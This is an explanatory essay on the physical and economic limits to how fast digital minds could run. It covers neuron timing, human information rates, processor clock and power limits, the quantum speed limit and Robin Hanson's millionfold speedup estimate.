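# Physical and economic limits on how fast digital minds can run

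## How fast brains are and what running faster means

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware instead of living tissue. Nobody has yet copied a human brain into a computer, but neuroscientists run large simulations of brain tissue, and language models already do some of the work that people do by thinking. Computer parts switch far faster than nerve cells, so a digital mind might think far faster than a person, and some estimates put the possible gain at a millionfold. How much of that gain is real depends on what "faster" means and on what determines how fast a brain works.

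Subjective time is time measured by a mind's own sequence of mental events. Speedup is the number of subjective seconds a mind experiences per second of clock time, taking an ordinary human as 1. At 1,000×, a subjective day takes 86 seconds of clock time and a subjective year takes just under nine hours. Speedup can also be below 1. At 0.1×, a subjective day takes ten days of clock time.

Engineers distinguish two kinds of speed, latency and throughput. Latency is the delay between the start of an operation and its result. Throughput is the total work done per second across all tasks. Adding machines usually raises throughput but often doesn't reduce latency, because many jobs contain serial steps, which cannot start until the previous step has finished.

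Suppose a mathematician needs ten years to prove a theorem, and each month's work depends on the previous month's results. A single copy of her running at 1,000× human speed would finish in under four days. A thousand copies at human speed would have the same total subjective time, a thousand seconds for every second on the clock, but none could start the second month's work until one of them had finished the first month's. They could try a thousand approaches at once, but the luckiest might save only a year or two. If the job were marking ten thousand exam papers, the difference would almost disappear, because each copy could mark ten. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's names for the two cases. A "speed superintelligence" does what a human intellect does, only much faster, while a "collective superintelligence"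 consists of a large number of smaller intellects.

What it means to speed up a mind also depends on the kind of mind. An emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's internal causal workings at a chosen level of detail. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, contrast it with a simulation, which only has to match the brain's outputs. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It would pick up the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make something up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Because an emulation reproduces the brain's workings, its speed can be measured as the seconds of brain activity computed per second of clock time. A general-purpose language model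 produces text token by token, at a rate that depends on the hardware, and has no biological original to compare with. Its speedup can only mean the time a person needs for a task divided by the time the model needs, and that ratio changes from task to task.

### The timings of neurons

Neurons signal to each other with impulses, brief swings in the voltage across the cell's membrane. Textbooks usually put the width of an impulse at about a millisecond, and peak firing rates are consistent with that. In *Long-term morphological and functional dynamics of human stem cell-derived neuronal networks*, the fastest firing among more than a thousand cultured human neurons reached 588 impulses per second, which leaves 1.7 milliseconds for each impulse and the recovery after it. That rate is an extreme. Inhibitory neurons, which damp the activity of others, can exceed 100 impulses per second, and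 Bostrom, in a passage quoted by Trazzi and Yampolskiy, takes 200 as the peak for biological neurons generally.

Neurons rarely fire near their peak rate. During tasks such as reading, neurons in the human temporal lobe fire 10 to 50 impulses per second for tens of seconds or minutes, according to *Human voltage-gated Na+ and K+ channel properties underlie sustained fast AP signaling*. The average across the mammalian cortex is only a few impulses per second, according to *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), which takes the figure from earlier work on the energy cost of firing. A cortical neuron that fires four one-millisecond impulses per second is silent more than 99% of the time.

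At a synapse, where one neuron meets the next, the impulse releases a chemical that drifts across a narrow gap. Published models of cortex set the delay at 0.2 milliseconds in *Dynamic Communications Between GABAA Switch, Local Connectivity, and Synapses During Cortical Development*, 0.5 in *Decodable Spectral Structure of Input Noise in a Layered Cortical Spiking Network*, and at least 1.5 in *Traces of Semantization, from Episodic to Semantic Memory*. Modellers chose these values, which differ partly because the longest also includes the signal's passage along the branches of the receiving cell.

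The receiving neuron then has to respond, which is the slow part. In *Scales*, a chapter of his 2016 book on emulated minds, *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson writes that real neurons usually take at least 20 milliseconds to react. Much of that time passes while small inputs add up to the threshold at which the cell fires. Yet the timing of an impulse can be much more precise than the length of this delay suggests. Zheng and Meister cite optic nerve fibres that mark the arrival of a visual feature to within a millisecond. So the "speed of a neuron" may be 1 millisecond or 20, depending on the question, and the choice changes an estimate of speedup by a factor of 20.

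Impulses also take time to travel. Hanson gives speeds of 0.5 to 120 metres per second for impulses in the fibres of the human brain, while signals on a circuit board move one million to 300 million times faster. A human brain is roughly 15 centimetres from front to back, so an impulse takes 300 milliseconds to cross it at 0.5 metres per second and 1.25 milliseconds at 120 metres per second.

Neither end of the range describes most signals within the cortex. The lower end is too high for local fibres, for which *Dynamic Communications* reports usual speeds of 0.1 to 0.5 metres per second. At 0.1 metres per second a signal would take 1.5 seconds to cross the brain, but such fibres mostly run short distances, and the signal covers a millimetre in 10 milliseconds. *Cortical dynamics in hand/forelimb S1 and M1 evoked by brief photostimulation* reports that in mice, activity set off by a flash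 of light on the paw travels to the cortex at an effective 3 metres per second. It then passes between two neighbouring cortical areas at only 0.14 metres per second, including delays at synapses. The human pathway from hand to cortex takes about as long as the mouse's, some 20 milliseconds, but covers a far longer distance, which implies a speed of around 50 metres per second. *Efficient communication dynamics on macro-connectome, and the propagation speed* gives a speed of 1.0 to 1.5 metres per second for signals spreading across the whole cortex. At that speed a signal would cross 15 centimetres in 100 to 150 milliseconds, which is much longer than an impulse lasts.

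### The hundred-step argument

People recognise a face or a word in about half a second. If a neuron needs around 5 milliseconds to take in its inputs and pass on a result, only about a hundred neurons can act one after another in that time. A conventional program gets very little done in a hundred instructions. The computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard made this argument in the early 1980s against theories that described thought as running a long program.

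The figure of a hundred steps in half a second is rough. If each step takes Hanson's 20 milliseconds, it falls to 25. Half a second is also generous, because reaction times include the time needed to carry out the response as well as the time needed to see, as Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996) point out in *Speed of processing in the human visual system*. Trazzi and Yampolskiy give 100 milliseconds as the upper figure for the brain's processing of a complex image, which is enough for twenty steps of 5 milliseconds or five steps of 20.

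The word "step" is open to objection because the brain has no central clock. Impulses arrive continuously, and a later region can start processing before an earlier one has finished. A single neuron may also combine thousands of inputs before it fires, which is much more than one computer instruction does, so a hundred neural steps correspond to a great many instructions. The argument also covers only snap recognition. A chess player who thinks about a move for ten minutes has time for 120,000 steps of 5 milliseconds, and the argument does not establish how many of those the thought needs.

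Even allowing for the objections, the brain's computation takes few steps in sequence and does an enormous amount in parallel. The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses, and most of its power has to come from their working at the same time. A digital mind with enough processors would therefore have to get through only a hundred or so neural steps in a row to recognise a face. If each step took 5 microseconds, recognition would take half a millisecond, and the mind would run at 1,000×. The time per step depends on how many machine operations it needs and how many processors can share the work without waiting for one another.

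### Ten bits per second

One can also measure human pace by counting choices, whatever the neurons do to produce them. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to one yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits per second, and their standard case is a fast typist. At 120 words per minute the typist produces two words a second, or ten characters. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so

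2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

In an interview with The Transmitter, Meister explains the same quantity by counting the different strings the typist could produce in the next second. There are about a thousand, or roughly 2¹⁰, which corresponds to 10 bits. The count excludes variations that don't change the text, such as how hard a finger lands on a key.

The fingers do not seem to limit the rate. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has around 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second while hardly moving. Zheng and Meister collected similar figures from laboratory studies and competitions going back most of a century.

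| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Choice-reaction experiments | about 5 |
| Tetris, top rank | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| StarCraft, professional player | 10 |
| Laboratory motor tasks | 10–12 |
| Blindfolded speedcubing (inspection) | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |
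| Speech, 17 languages | 39 |

"About ten" therefore covers a range from 5 to 50. Some of the spread probably comes from the method. The rates for listening and speaking should be nearly equal, but they differ threefold in the table, and an analyst who allows less for how predictable a language is will count more bits in the same sentence.

Even a factor of five is small compared with the gap that Zheng and Meister study. The light-sensing cones of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, roughly a hundred million times the information rate of human behaviour. A single cortical neuron, at about 2 bits per impulse and a few impulses per second, transmits roughly as much as the whole person. Zheng and Meister attribute the gap most immediately to a central stage of thought that handles one thing at a time, though they regard the reason the brain works this way as unexplained.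 People given two tasks at once delay the second until they have dealt with the first, and chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one by one. Meister told Scientific American that the discrepancy would be smaller if the brain ran a thousand thoughts in parallel at 10 bits per second each. Such a brain would have a thousand times the throughput, but it would not finish any single thought sooner.

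The main criticism is that the figure leaves out movements people control without thinking. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, report that the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski raised this objection in a published comment. They accept that deliberate thought seems to be this slow, but say that unconscious control of movement is faster, and they think it uses most of the nervous system's neurons. Sauerbrei had already told The New York Times (2024) that counting the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a vastly higher rate, though he called the case for conscious tasks "pretty airtight". In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle calculates that describing fourteen groups of joints with ten positions each, sampled ten times a second, takes about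 465 bits per second. Angle works at Paradromics, which makes brain implants and has an interest in high data rates. His estimate measures the information needed to record a posture, which may be much more than a person decides about it.

A less settled objection is that all these measurements come from people acting through their bodies. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, finds the low rate unsurprising because it reflects the choice of slowly changing goals, while trained reflexes and the body's mechanics handle the details. But he allows that a faster inner stream of plans could exist, and treats its size as an empirical question. For conscious, deliberate work, the estimate looks accurate to within a factor of a few.

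The human rate of 10 bits per second does not limit digital minds. An emulation running at 1,000× would produce 10,000 bits per second of real time, but still 10 per subjective second, the same as the person it copied. Zheng and Meister expect machines to take over driving "with cognition at kilobits/s", and advise people to stay off the roads when that happens.

### Why biology is slow

An impulse depends on ion channels, which are gate-like proteins in the cell's membrane. Sodium channels open and let sodium ions (charged atoms) rush in. Potassium channels open a moment later and let potassium ions out, which restores the voltage. The proteins have to change shape, enough ions have to cross to charge the membrane, and the sodium channels need time to recover before they can open again. These movements of large molecules take from a fraction of a millisecond to a few milliseconds. Evolution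 can tune them within limits. *Human voltage-gated Na+ and K+ channel properties* compared human and mouse neurons during trains of impulses. After 200 impulses at 70 per second, the typical mouse impulse rose at only 0.56 times its original speed, while human impulses kept their shape much better. The human advantage was less than twofold, and it was more in steadiness than in speed.

An axon, the long fibre that carries a neuron's impulses, conducts slowly because each stretch of its membrane has to charge the next until the channels there open. A thicker axon conducts faster because it resists the current less. Myelin, a fatty insulation around some axons, also speeds conduction by letting the impulse skip from one gap in the insulation to the next. In a myelinated axon, speed rises roughly in proportion to diameter, so doubling the speed quadruples the volume. In a bare axon, speed rises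 only with the square root of the diameter, so doubling it takes sixteen times the volume. Thicker axons would also push the cells apart and lengthen the paths between them.

The anatomy fits this trade-off because the axons that take up more space are on the links where delay would do the most harm. Axons that stay within a patch of cortex are 0.1 to 1 micrometre thick and mostly without myelin, according to *Communication and wiring in the cortical connectome*, while those that link distant areas are about 1 to 3 micrometres thick in macaque monkeys and mostly have myelin.

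Energy also limits how fast neurons can signal. After every impulse the cell has to pump the ions back, and the pumps run on ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel. *Brain activity and cognition* cites a figure of about 10,000 ATP molecules for each bit of visual information in the blowfly. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate that communication between neurons in human cortex takes 35 times as much energy as computation. The volume and energy use of axons rise with the square of the rate at which they transmit, so axons that carried twice as much per second would need four times the energy. The brain already draws about 20 watts, and an animal would have to find more food to supply the extra energy.

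An animal might also gain little from a faster brain. Jiang notes that mammalian brains have grown several thousandfold in volume over evolution, yet the frequencies of their main rhythms have hardly changed. He cites the neuroscientist György Buzsáki's suggestion that the body sets this pace, because the proteins that make muscles contract are much the same in all mammals, so commands to the muscles have to arrive within much the same window, whatever the size of the brain. Zheng and Meister add that our ancestors settled in a niche where the world is slow enough for 10 bits per second to suffice. An emulation with a simulated body could avoid this constraint by running brain, muscles and surroundings at the same multiple, but one that worked through a robot would still be limited by how fast the robot could move.

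## How fast a switch can be

A desktop processor's clock ticks around five billion times per second, or five million times during the millisecond that a nerve impulse lasts. The processor's switches are transistors, in which a voltage on one terminal controls whether current flows between two others. A transistor can switch many times in one tick, but each tick has to last long enough for a whole chain of them to switch one after another.

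### What happens in one tick

Engineers wire a few transistors together into a gate, which computes a simple function. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, and an inverter turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. To change its output, a gate has to charge or discharge the wire leading to the next gates. The delay is roughly the charge divided by the current the transistors can supply.

Rows of one-bit latches separate the chains of gates. At each tick, one row releases its bits into the gates, and the next row captures the results at the following tick. If that tick comes while the slowest chain is still changing, the latches capture wrong values, so a cycle must last as long as the slowest chain takes, plus a margin.

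Engineers usually measure the length of a chain of gates in units of the delay of one inverter driving four others like it. *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006) models a chip with 20 such delays between latches. A 4 gigahertz (GHz) clock ticks four billion times per second, so each cycle lasts 250 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). With 20 delays per cycle, a signal has 12.5 picoseconds to pass through each gate, a rate of 80 billion gates per second.

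A designer can raise the clock rate without faster transistors by cutting each chain of gates into shorter pieces and putting latches between them. This is called pipelining. As on an assembly line, a new instruction enters before the previous one has left. Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues report in *CPU DB*, a database of 790 processors, that Intel's 80386 had two stages and one version of the Pentium 4 had more than 30. But each instruction still has to pass through much the same gates, plus the extra latches, and an instruction that needs the previous one's result has to wait for it. Pipelining therefore mostly increases throughput, and a long run of serial steps speeds up much less than the clock rate suggests.

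### Why clocks stopped rising

Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004, was released in 1971 and ran at up to 740 kilohertz. By the early 2000s, clocks were more than four thousand times faster. Smaller transistors account for part of the increase, and shorter pipeline stages account for much of the rest. Danowitz and colleagues estimated in 2012 that processors would have been running at about 500 megahertz if clock speeds had risen only as much as gate speeds.

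Power ended the rise. The power that a chip uses for switching is approximately

P ≈ C·V²·f

where V is the supply voltage and f the clock rate. C is the capacitance that switches in an average cycle, meaning the charge needed for each volt on all the wires that change. Charging a wire to voltage V takes a charge of C·V, and the supply delivers it at V volts, so each charge and discharge turns C·V² of energy into heat. The chip repeats this f times per second. Current that leaks through switched-off transistors adds to the total, typically around 30% of the switching power in a well-optimised design.

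For three decades a rule of miniaturisation kept this power manageable. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, showed what happens if engineers divide all the dimensions of a transistor and its voltages by the same factor κ, while multiplying by κ the concentration of the impurities that make silicon conduct. The results follow from the power equation:

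| Quantity | Multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Capacitance of a gate and its wires | 1/κ |
| Voltage | 1/κ |
| Energy per switch (C·V²) | 1/κ³ |
| Clock rate | κ |
| Power per gate | 1/κ² |
| Gates per unit of area | κ² |
| Power per unit of area | 1 |

According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), κ was typically 1.4 for each generation of chips. Each generation therefore fit twice as many gates in the same area and ran them 1.4 times faster without giving off more heat. The 1974 team tested the rule with κ = 5 by shrinking a transistor's channel from 5 micrometres to 1. When the team rescaled voltage and current by a factor of five, the small transistor's electrical curves matched the large one's.

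The same paper noted an exception that later proved decisive. A transistor still leaks a small current below its threshold voltage, and this current falls exponentially as the voltage on the control terminal drops. How steeply it falls depends on temperature, so miniaturisation doesn't make it steeper. In Dennard and colleagues' 2006 analysis, lowering the threshold by about 100 millivolts let ten times as much current leak at a chip's operating temperature. At some point, lowering the threshold further wastes more energy through leakage than it saves in switching. The supply voltage then has to stop falling too, because a transistor whose supply is barely above its threshold is very slow.

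Manufacturers reached that point with a supply of about 1 volt. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) explains that the insulating layer under the transistor's control terminal also leaked badly once it was less than seven atoms thick. A 2007 redesign with a different insulator, such as hafnium oxide, reduced this leakage but did not allow a lower voltage. With voltage fixed, shrinking everything by a factor of 1.4 and raising the clock speed by the same factor doubles the heat per unit of area.

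Chips were already hot by then, because the industry had never followed the rule strictly. It kept supply voltages at 5 volts well into the 1990s and then lowered them more slowly than it shrank the transistors, since a higher voltage made the gates faster. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues report in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that designers also roughly doubled clock speeds each generation, where the rule allowed a factor of 1.4. Power per unit area rose about thirtyfold between the mid-1980s and 2005. The National Research Council put the limit for air cooling at about 130 watts per processor, and the fastest chips were close to it.

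### The cube rule

A faster clock usually needs a higher voltage, because gates switch faster when a higher voltage drives more current through them. If the voltage rises in proportion to the clock rate, f can replace V in the power equation, so power grows as f³. A 10% faster clock then takes 33% more power, and a clock twice as fast takes eight times the power. The doubled clock finishes a job in half the time, so the job takes four times the energy.

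The cube is an approximation for the middle of a chip's working range. In their 2006 analysis, Dennard and colleagues found that energy per operation rose as V to the power 2.5, somewhat more steeply than the square. At high voltage, each further gain in speed takes more energy than the last. Horowitz and colleagues calculated that, for an inverter of that period, the same small gain in speed took about 60 times as much energy at 1 volt as at 0.55 volts. Near the threshold voltage, speed falls so quickly as the voltage drops that slowing down saves little energy.

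The rule also explains why manufacturers turned to chips with several processor cores after 2005. Suppose a chip replaces one core with two that run at half the clock rate. Each uses an eighth of the power, so together they do the same work for a quarter of the power. In practice the saving is smaller, because the chip has to distribute the work and collect the results, and may not be able to halve its voltage. The throughput is also the same only if the work can be split evenly between the two cores. A chain of serial steps takes twice as long on the two-core chip.

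### Clock rates now

According to TU Wien's *CPU clock speed*, the fastest chips with 130-nanometre transistors were one of AMD's and an Intel Pentium 4 that ran at 3.46 GHz. A lecture from the University of Missouri–St. Louis puts the practical ceiling at around 4 GHz from 2006. It has since risen a little. AMD's Ryzen 9 9950X3D, a desktop processor from 2025, reaches 5.7 GHz, and its Ryzen 7 9850X3D, from January 2026, reaches 5.6 GHz. These are peak rates, which a chip generally can't hold with every core busy. The best desktop clock speeds have risen by a factor of about 1.6 in two decades.

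The accelerators that run language models have slower clocks than desktop processors. AMD's MI355X, from 2025, peaks at 2.4 GHz, and Nvidia's data-centre chips from the same period run at about 2 GHz. They do thousands of multiplications at once, and the cube rule favours many slow units over a few fast ones when the work can be divided. An accelerator has far more throughput than a desktop processor, but it doesn't complete a single step through its circuits any faster.

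Hobbyists have pushed ordinary processors much further for short periods. SkatterBencher's *CPU Overclocking World Record History* traces the record from 266 megahertz in 1996 to 9,121.61 megahertz in 2023, which is less than twice the clock rate of the fastest processors on sale. Recent record attempts use liquid helium to cool the chip, and the machine only has to stay stable long enough to log the clock rate. Silicon transistors wired into a full processor don't seem able to run another ten times faster.

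### Faster devices

Some individual devices are hundreds of times faster than a processor's clock. In 2015, engineers at Northrop Grumman, an American defence company, reported an amplifier that worked at 1 terahertz, a trillion cycles per second. Its transistors used indium phosphide, in which electrons move more easily than in silicon. This frequency is a poor guide to computing speed, though, because the transistors only had to strengthen a small, smooth wave, while a logic gate has to swing a wire fully from 0 to 1 and drive several other gates.

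Gate delays are a fairer comparison. In 2016 the German research institute IHP reported a delay of 1.34 picoseconds for gates made with silicon-germanium transistors. A chain of 20 such gates would finish in 27 picoseconds, fast enough for a 37 GHz clock. But these gates use bipolar transistors in a type of circuit that draws current even when its output isn't changing. At one milliwatt per gate, a modest processor of ten million gates would use 10 kilowatts.

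The computer industry has already given up faster transistors once for this reason. Until the 1980s, many computers used bipolar transistors or an older silicon design that also drew power continuously. By the middle of the decade, most processor designers had moved to CMOS, the kind of circuit in nearly all chips today. CMOS gates were slower, but they used almost no power except while switching. The National Research Council explains that a gate is switching only about 1% of the time even in a busy machine, so the change cut power by a factor of more than 30. Designers could use the power they saved to run many more gates.

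Superconducting logic avoids much of the heat. Its switch is the Josephson junction, two superconductors with a thin barrier between them, which can emit a voltage pulse lasting about a picosecond. In 1999 a group at Stony Brook University ran a small superconducting circuit that passes on every other pulse it receives at up to 770 GHz. Complete processors are much slower. In 2020 a team from Japanese universities reported a 4-bit processor that ran at 32 GHz on 6.5 milliwatts.

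Even 32 GHz overstates the gain for serial work. Every gate in that processor needs its own clock pulse, so a signal passes through one gate per tick, or 32 billion per second. In the silicon chip with 20 gate delays per cycle, a signal passes through 80 billion gates per second at 4 GHz. A superconducting gate may do more than an inverter, which narrows the difference, but the eightfold advantage in clock rate largely disappears when each step depends on the last. Junctions are also much larger than transistors, so a chip holds far fewer of them, and superconducting memory is bulky. The circuits must be cooled to a few degrees above absolute zero. Frank points out in *Approaching the Physical Limits of Computing* that this doesn't reduce the minimum energy needed for a reliable bit, because the waste heat must still be released into surroundings at room temperature.

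Switches driven by light can be faster than either. In 2020 the Japanese company NTT reported an optical switch that changed state in 260 femtoseconds (0.26 picoseconds), and in 2025 a team at the University of Arizona used laser pulses to switch a current in graphene in less than one femtosecond. Beams of light normally pass through each other without effect, so an optical switch needs a material in which one beam changes how another travels, and the controlling beam usually has to be intense. NTT's switch used 35 femtojoules per operation, which was low for an optical switch, but by Frank's estimate the signals in electronic logic already carried only about one femtojoule in 2005.

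An optical computer would also need a way to store bits and switches whose output is strong enough to control several others, both of which are hard to achieve with light. Size is another difficulty, because the light in such devices has a wavelength of more than a micrometre, while a transistor's working parts measure tens of nanometres. Light travels only 78 micrometres in 260 femtoseconds, so a large circuit with switches this fast would spend most of its time sending signals between them.

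### The quantum limit

Physics does set a maximum rate of change, whatever the material. A computer performs a step by moving from one state to another, and the step counts only if the two states are distinguishable. In quantum mechanics two states are perfectly distinguishable when they are orthogonal, which means that a suitable measurement can tell them apart with certainty. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a system with average energy E, counted from its lowest possible energy, needs at least

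t = h/4E

to reach an orthogonal state. Here h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds.

A quantum state is a combination of parts with definite energies, and each part oscillates at a frequency proportional to its energy. The state becomes distinguishable from its starting point when the parts have drifted far enough out of step to cancel. A system with more energy can therefore change sooner.

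The proof takes only a few lines. If the part with energy Eₙ has probability pₙ, the overlap between the state at time t and the starting state is

S(t) = Σ pₙ·e^(−2πi·Eₙt/h)

and the states are orthogonal when S(t) = 0. For any x of zero or more, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this to every part and adding up gives

Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π)·Im S

where Re S and Im S are the real and imaginary parts of S. Both are zero when S is zero, which leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, so t cannot be less than h/4E.

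An older limit by Mandelstam and Tamm had the same form but used the spread of the energy instead of its average. That limit alone would seem to let a state with a modest average energy change almost instantly if its energy spread were enormous. The new theorem ruled this out. Levitin and Toffoli (2009) later combined the two limits in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics* and proved that a state can reach the combined limit exactly only if the spread equals the average.

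One electronvolt, the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt, is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. The shortest time for a change is then

6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ / (4 × 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹) ≈ 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds

which allows about 10¹⁵ operations per second. This is the rate for flipping back and forth between two states. A system that passes through a long sequence of different states can go only half as fast.

### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

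Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* applies the theorem to a one-kilogram, one-litre computer. If all its mass were available as energy, the computer would have 9 × 10¹⁶ joules (from E = mc²) and could perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. This total doesn't depend on how many gates share the energy. A million gates sharing it equally would each run at a millionth of the rate of a single gate using all of it.

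The laptop's memory would hold about 2 × 10³¹ bits, and its contents would be a gas of radiation at more than half a billion degrees. With the operations divided among the bits, each bit could flip roughly 10¹⁹ times per second. Light takes about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ seconds to cross the machine's 10 centimetres, and Lloyd calculates that each bit could flip about 10¹⁰ times in that interval. Nearly all the computation would therefore have to happen between close neighbours. The laptop would be extremely parallel, and a single train of thought that needed all its parts could use only a tiny fraction of its speed.

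By the same measure, an ordinary chip is closer to serial. Light would cross a 2-centimetre-wide chip in 67 picoseconds, about five times the 12.5-picosecond gate delay. The ratio is higher for real signals, which travel more slowly than light, and faster gates would raise it further because the distance stays the same.

Making the laptop smaller reduces the crossing time, but for ordinary matter the ratio stays above one. It falls below one only when the kilogram is compressed into a black hole, with a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres. The hole could store about 4 × 10¹⁶ bits and would still perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second in total. With so few bits, each gets far more energy and flips much faster, but the time a signal takes to travel around the hole falls even more. Lloyd calculates a ratio of ln 2/π, or about 0.22. A signal can therefore reach every other bit within the time of a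 single operation, so the whole machine works as one serial computer. It would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, after about 10³² operations. Establishing whether a black hole can compute at all would require a theory of quantum gravity, which nobody has yet.

Lloyd didn't offer any of this as a design. Just to get rid of its errors, the one-litre laptop would have to radiate 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun. In real computers, nearly all the energy is in the mass of the atoms, where it does no computing, and each bit uses a great many particles when one would be enough. Lloyd's version for ordinary matter, with one bit per atomic nucleus and normal electromagnetic forces, would still allow about 10¹⁵ operations per bit per second.

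A computer can reach the quantum limit and still be slow. Lloyd notes that some small quantum computers of the time, which stored bits in the spins of atomic nuclei, flipped them as quickly as the theorem allows. They were slow because the energies involved were tiny. At the limit, a flip that takes a microsecond needs only about a billionth of an electronvolt.

Ordinary logic needs far more energy than that to withstand thermal noise. Frank calculates that a bit at room temperature needs about one electronvolt to keep random thermal motion from corrupting more than about one bit in 6 × 10¹⁶. At one electronvolt, the quantum limit is 10¹⁵ operations per second, 250,000 times the rate of a 4 GHz clock. The signals in 2005 chips carried about 10,000 electronvolts, which would allow 10¹⁹ changes per second, but a gate with a 12.5-picosecond delay can switch only 8 × 10¹⁰ times per second, roughly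 a hundred million times slower. Unless chips use adiabatic circuits to recover some of the signal energy, they turn all of it into heat at nearly every switch, and the heat becomes unmanageable long before the switching rate approaches the quantum limit.

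## From switching speed to speed of thought

A 3 GHz processor ticks three billion times per second, and a busy neuron fires about a hundred times per second, so the processor ticks about 30 million times for each firing. Each tick does much less work than a firing, because a neuron combines thousands of inputs before it fires and a computer needs many ticks to do the same. People sometimes quote ratios like 30 million as the speedup of a digital mind, but these ratios don't account for this difference.

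The firing rate is also a poor measure of how fast a brain thinks. If a brain's neurons fired half as often, the ratio would double, even if the brain thought just as quickly.

### The speedup formula

A brain simulation usually advances in steps. From the present state of every neuron and synapse, the program calculates their state a short time later, and it can't start the next step until it has that result. With enough processors to work on all the neurons at once,

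speedup = simulated time per step ÷ (machine cycles per step × cycle time + memory delay + message delay)

Only serial cycles count toward the time a computation takes, and even adding up a neuron's inputs takes few of them. Circuits can add 10,000 inputs simultaneously in pairs, then keep pairing and adding the results until they reach the total after 14 rounds.

Suppose each step simulates 0.1 milliseconds of brain activity and takes 1,000 serial cycles at 3 GHz. Those cycles take a third of a microsecond, so the speedup is 300×. If the processors also wait one microsecond per step for memory and messages, the speedup falls to 75×. Doubling the clock rate would then raise it only to 86×.

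The messages are unavoidable because neurons on different processors affect each other. Végh and Tisan (2019), in *The need for modern computing paradigm*, explain that processors may move through simulated time at different rates, so one could receive a signal that another sent from later in simulated time. To prevent this, the processors have to stop regularly and wait for each other. A processor at the end of a cable dozens of metres long spends several hundred clock cycles waiting for signals to travel. The slowness of biology helps a little, because an impulse usually takes at least a few tenths of a millisecond to affect the next neuron, so processors can complete several 0.1-millisecond steps between exchanges.

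Instead of using fixed time steps, a program can also jump from one event, such as the arrival of an impulse, to the next. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap for copying brains into computers, expect this to save little time. A neuron with 10,000 synapses, each receiving one impulse per second, has to respond to an impulse every 0.1 milliseconds on average.

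### Hanson's millionfold estimate

The best-known estimate of a millionfold speedup, from Robin Hanson's *Scales*, has one part for sending signals and one for computing them.

Signals travel one million to 300 million times faster on circuit boards than in nerve fibres. If signal delays limit the speed of an emulation, these ratios are the maximum speedup for hardware the size of a brain. The limit is proportionally higher for smaller hardware and lower for larger hardware. If an emulation's signals had to cross a 100-metre data centre at half the speed of light, each crossing would take 0.67 microseconds. The fastest impulses cross a brain in 1.25 milliseconds, so the maximum speedup would be about 1,900×. But few of the brain's signals travel that fast. Activity takes 100 milliseconds or more to spread across the cortex, and compared with that, the same data centre could reach 150,000×.

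For the second part, Hanson takes 20 milliseconds as the time a neuron needs to react and 1.5 picoseconds as the switching time of the fastest electronic circuits. If a parallel program could compute one firing in 10,000 of these circuit cycles, it would take 15 nanoseconds, and

20 milliseconds ÷ 15 nanoseconds ≈ 1.3 million.

Hanson considers this feasible because quite complex parallel programs can run in 10,000 cycles. He adds that energy and cooling must be cheap enough to make such fast circuits profitable. If they aren't, the "top cheap speed", his term for the highest speed at which cost is roughly proportional to speed, could be lower. Even so, Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, expects cost to stay proportional up to at least a million times human speed.

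The result changes a great deal with the inputs:

| Simulated time per step | Serial cycles per step | Cycle time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 10,000 | 1.5 ps | 1,300,000× |
| 20 ms | 10,000 | 30 ps | 67,000× |
| 20 ms | 10,000 | 0.33 ns (3 GHz) | 6,000× |
| 0.1 ms | 10,000 | 0.33 ns (3 GHz) | 30× |

The second row assumes that a processor needs 20 gate delays per cycle, so gates that switch in 1.5 picoseconds give a cycle of 30 picoseconds. The third row uses the clock speed of an ordinary chip, which makes the estimate about 220 times lower than Hanson's. Shortening the neuron's step from 20 milliseconds to 0.1 lowers it by another factor of 200. The millionfold figure therefore depends about equally on circuits that nobody has built into a large processor and on treating a neuron's whole 20-millisecond reaction as one step.

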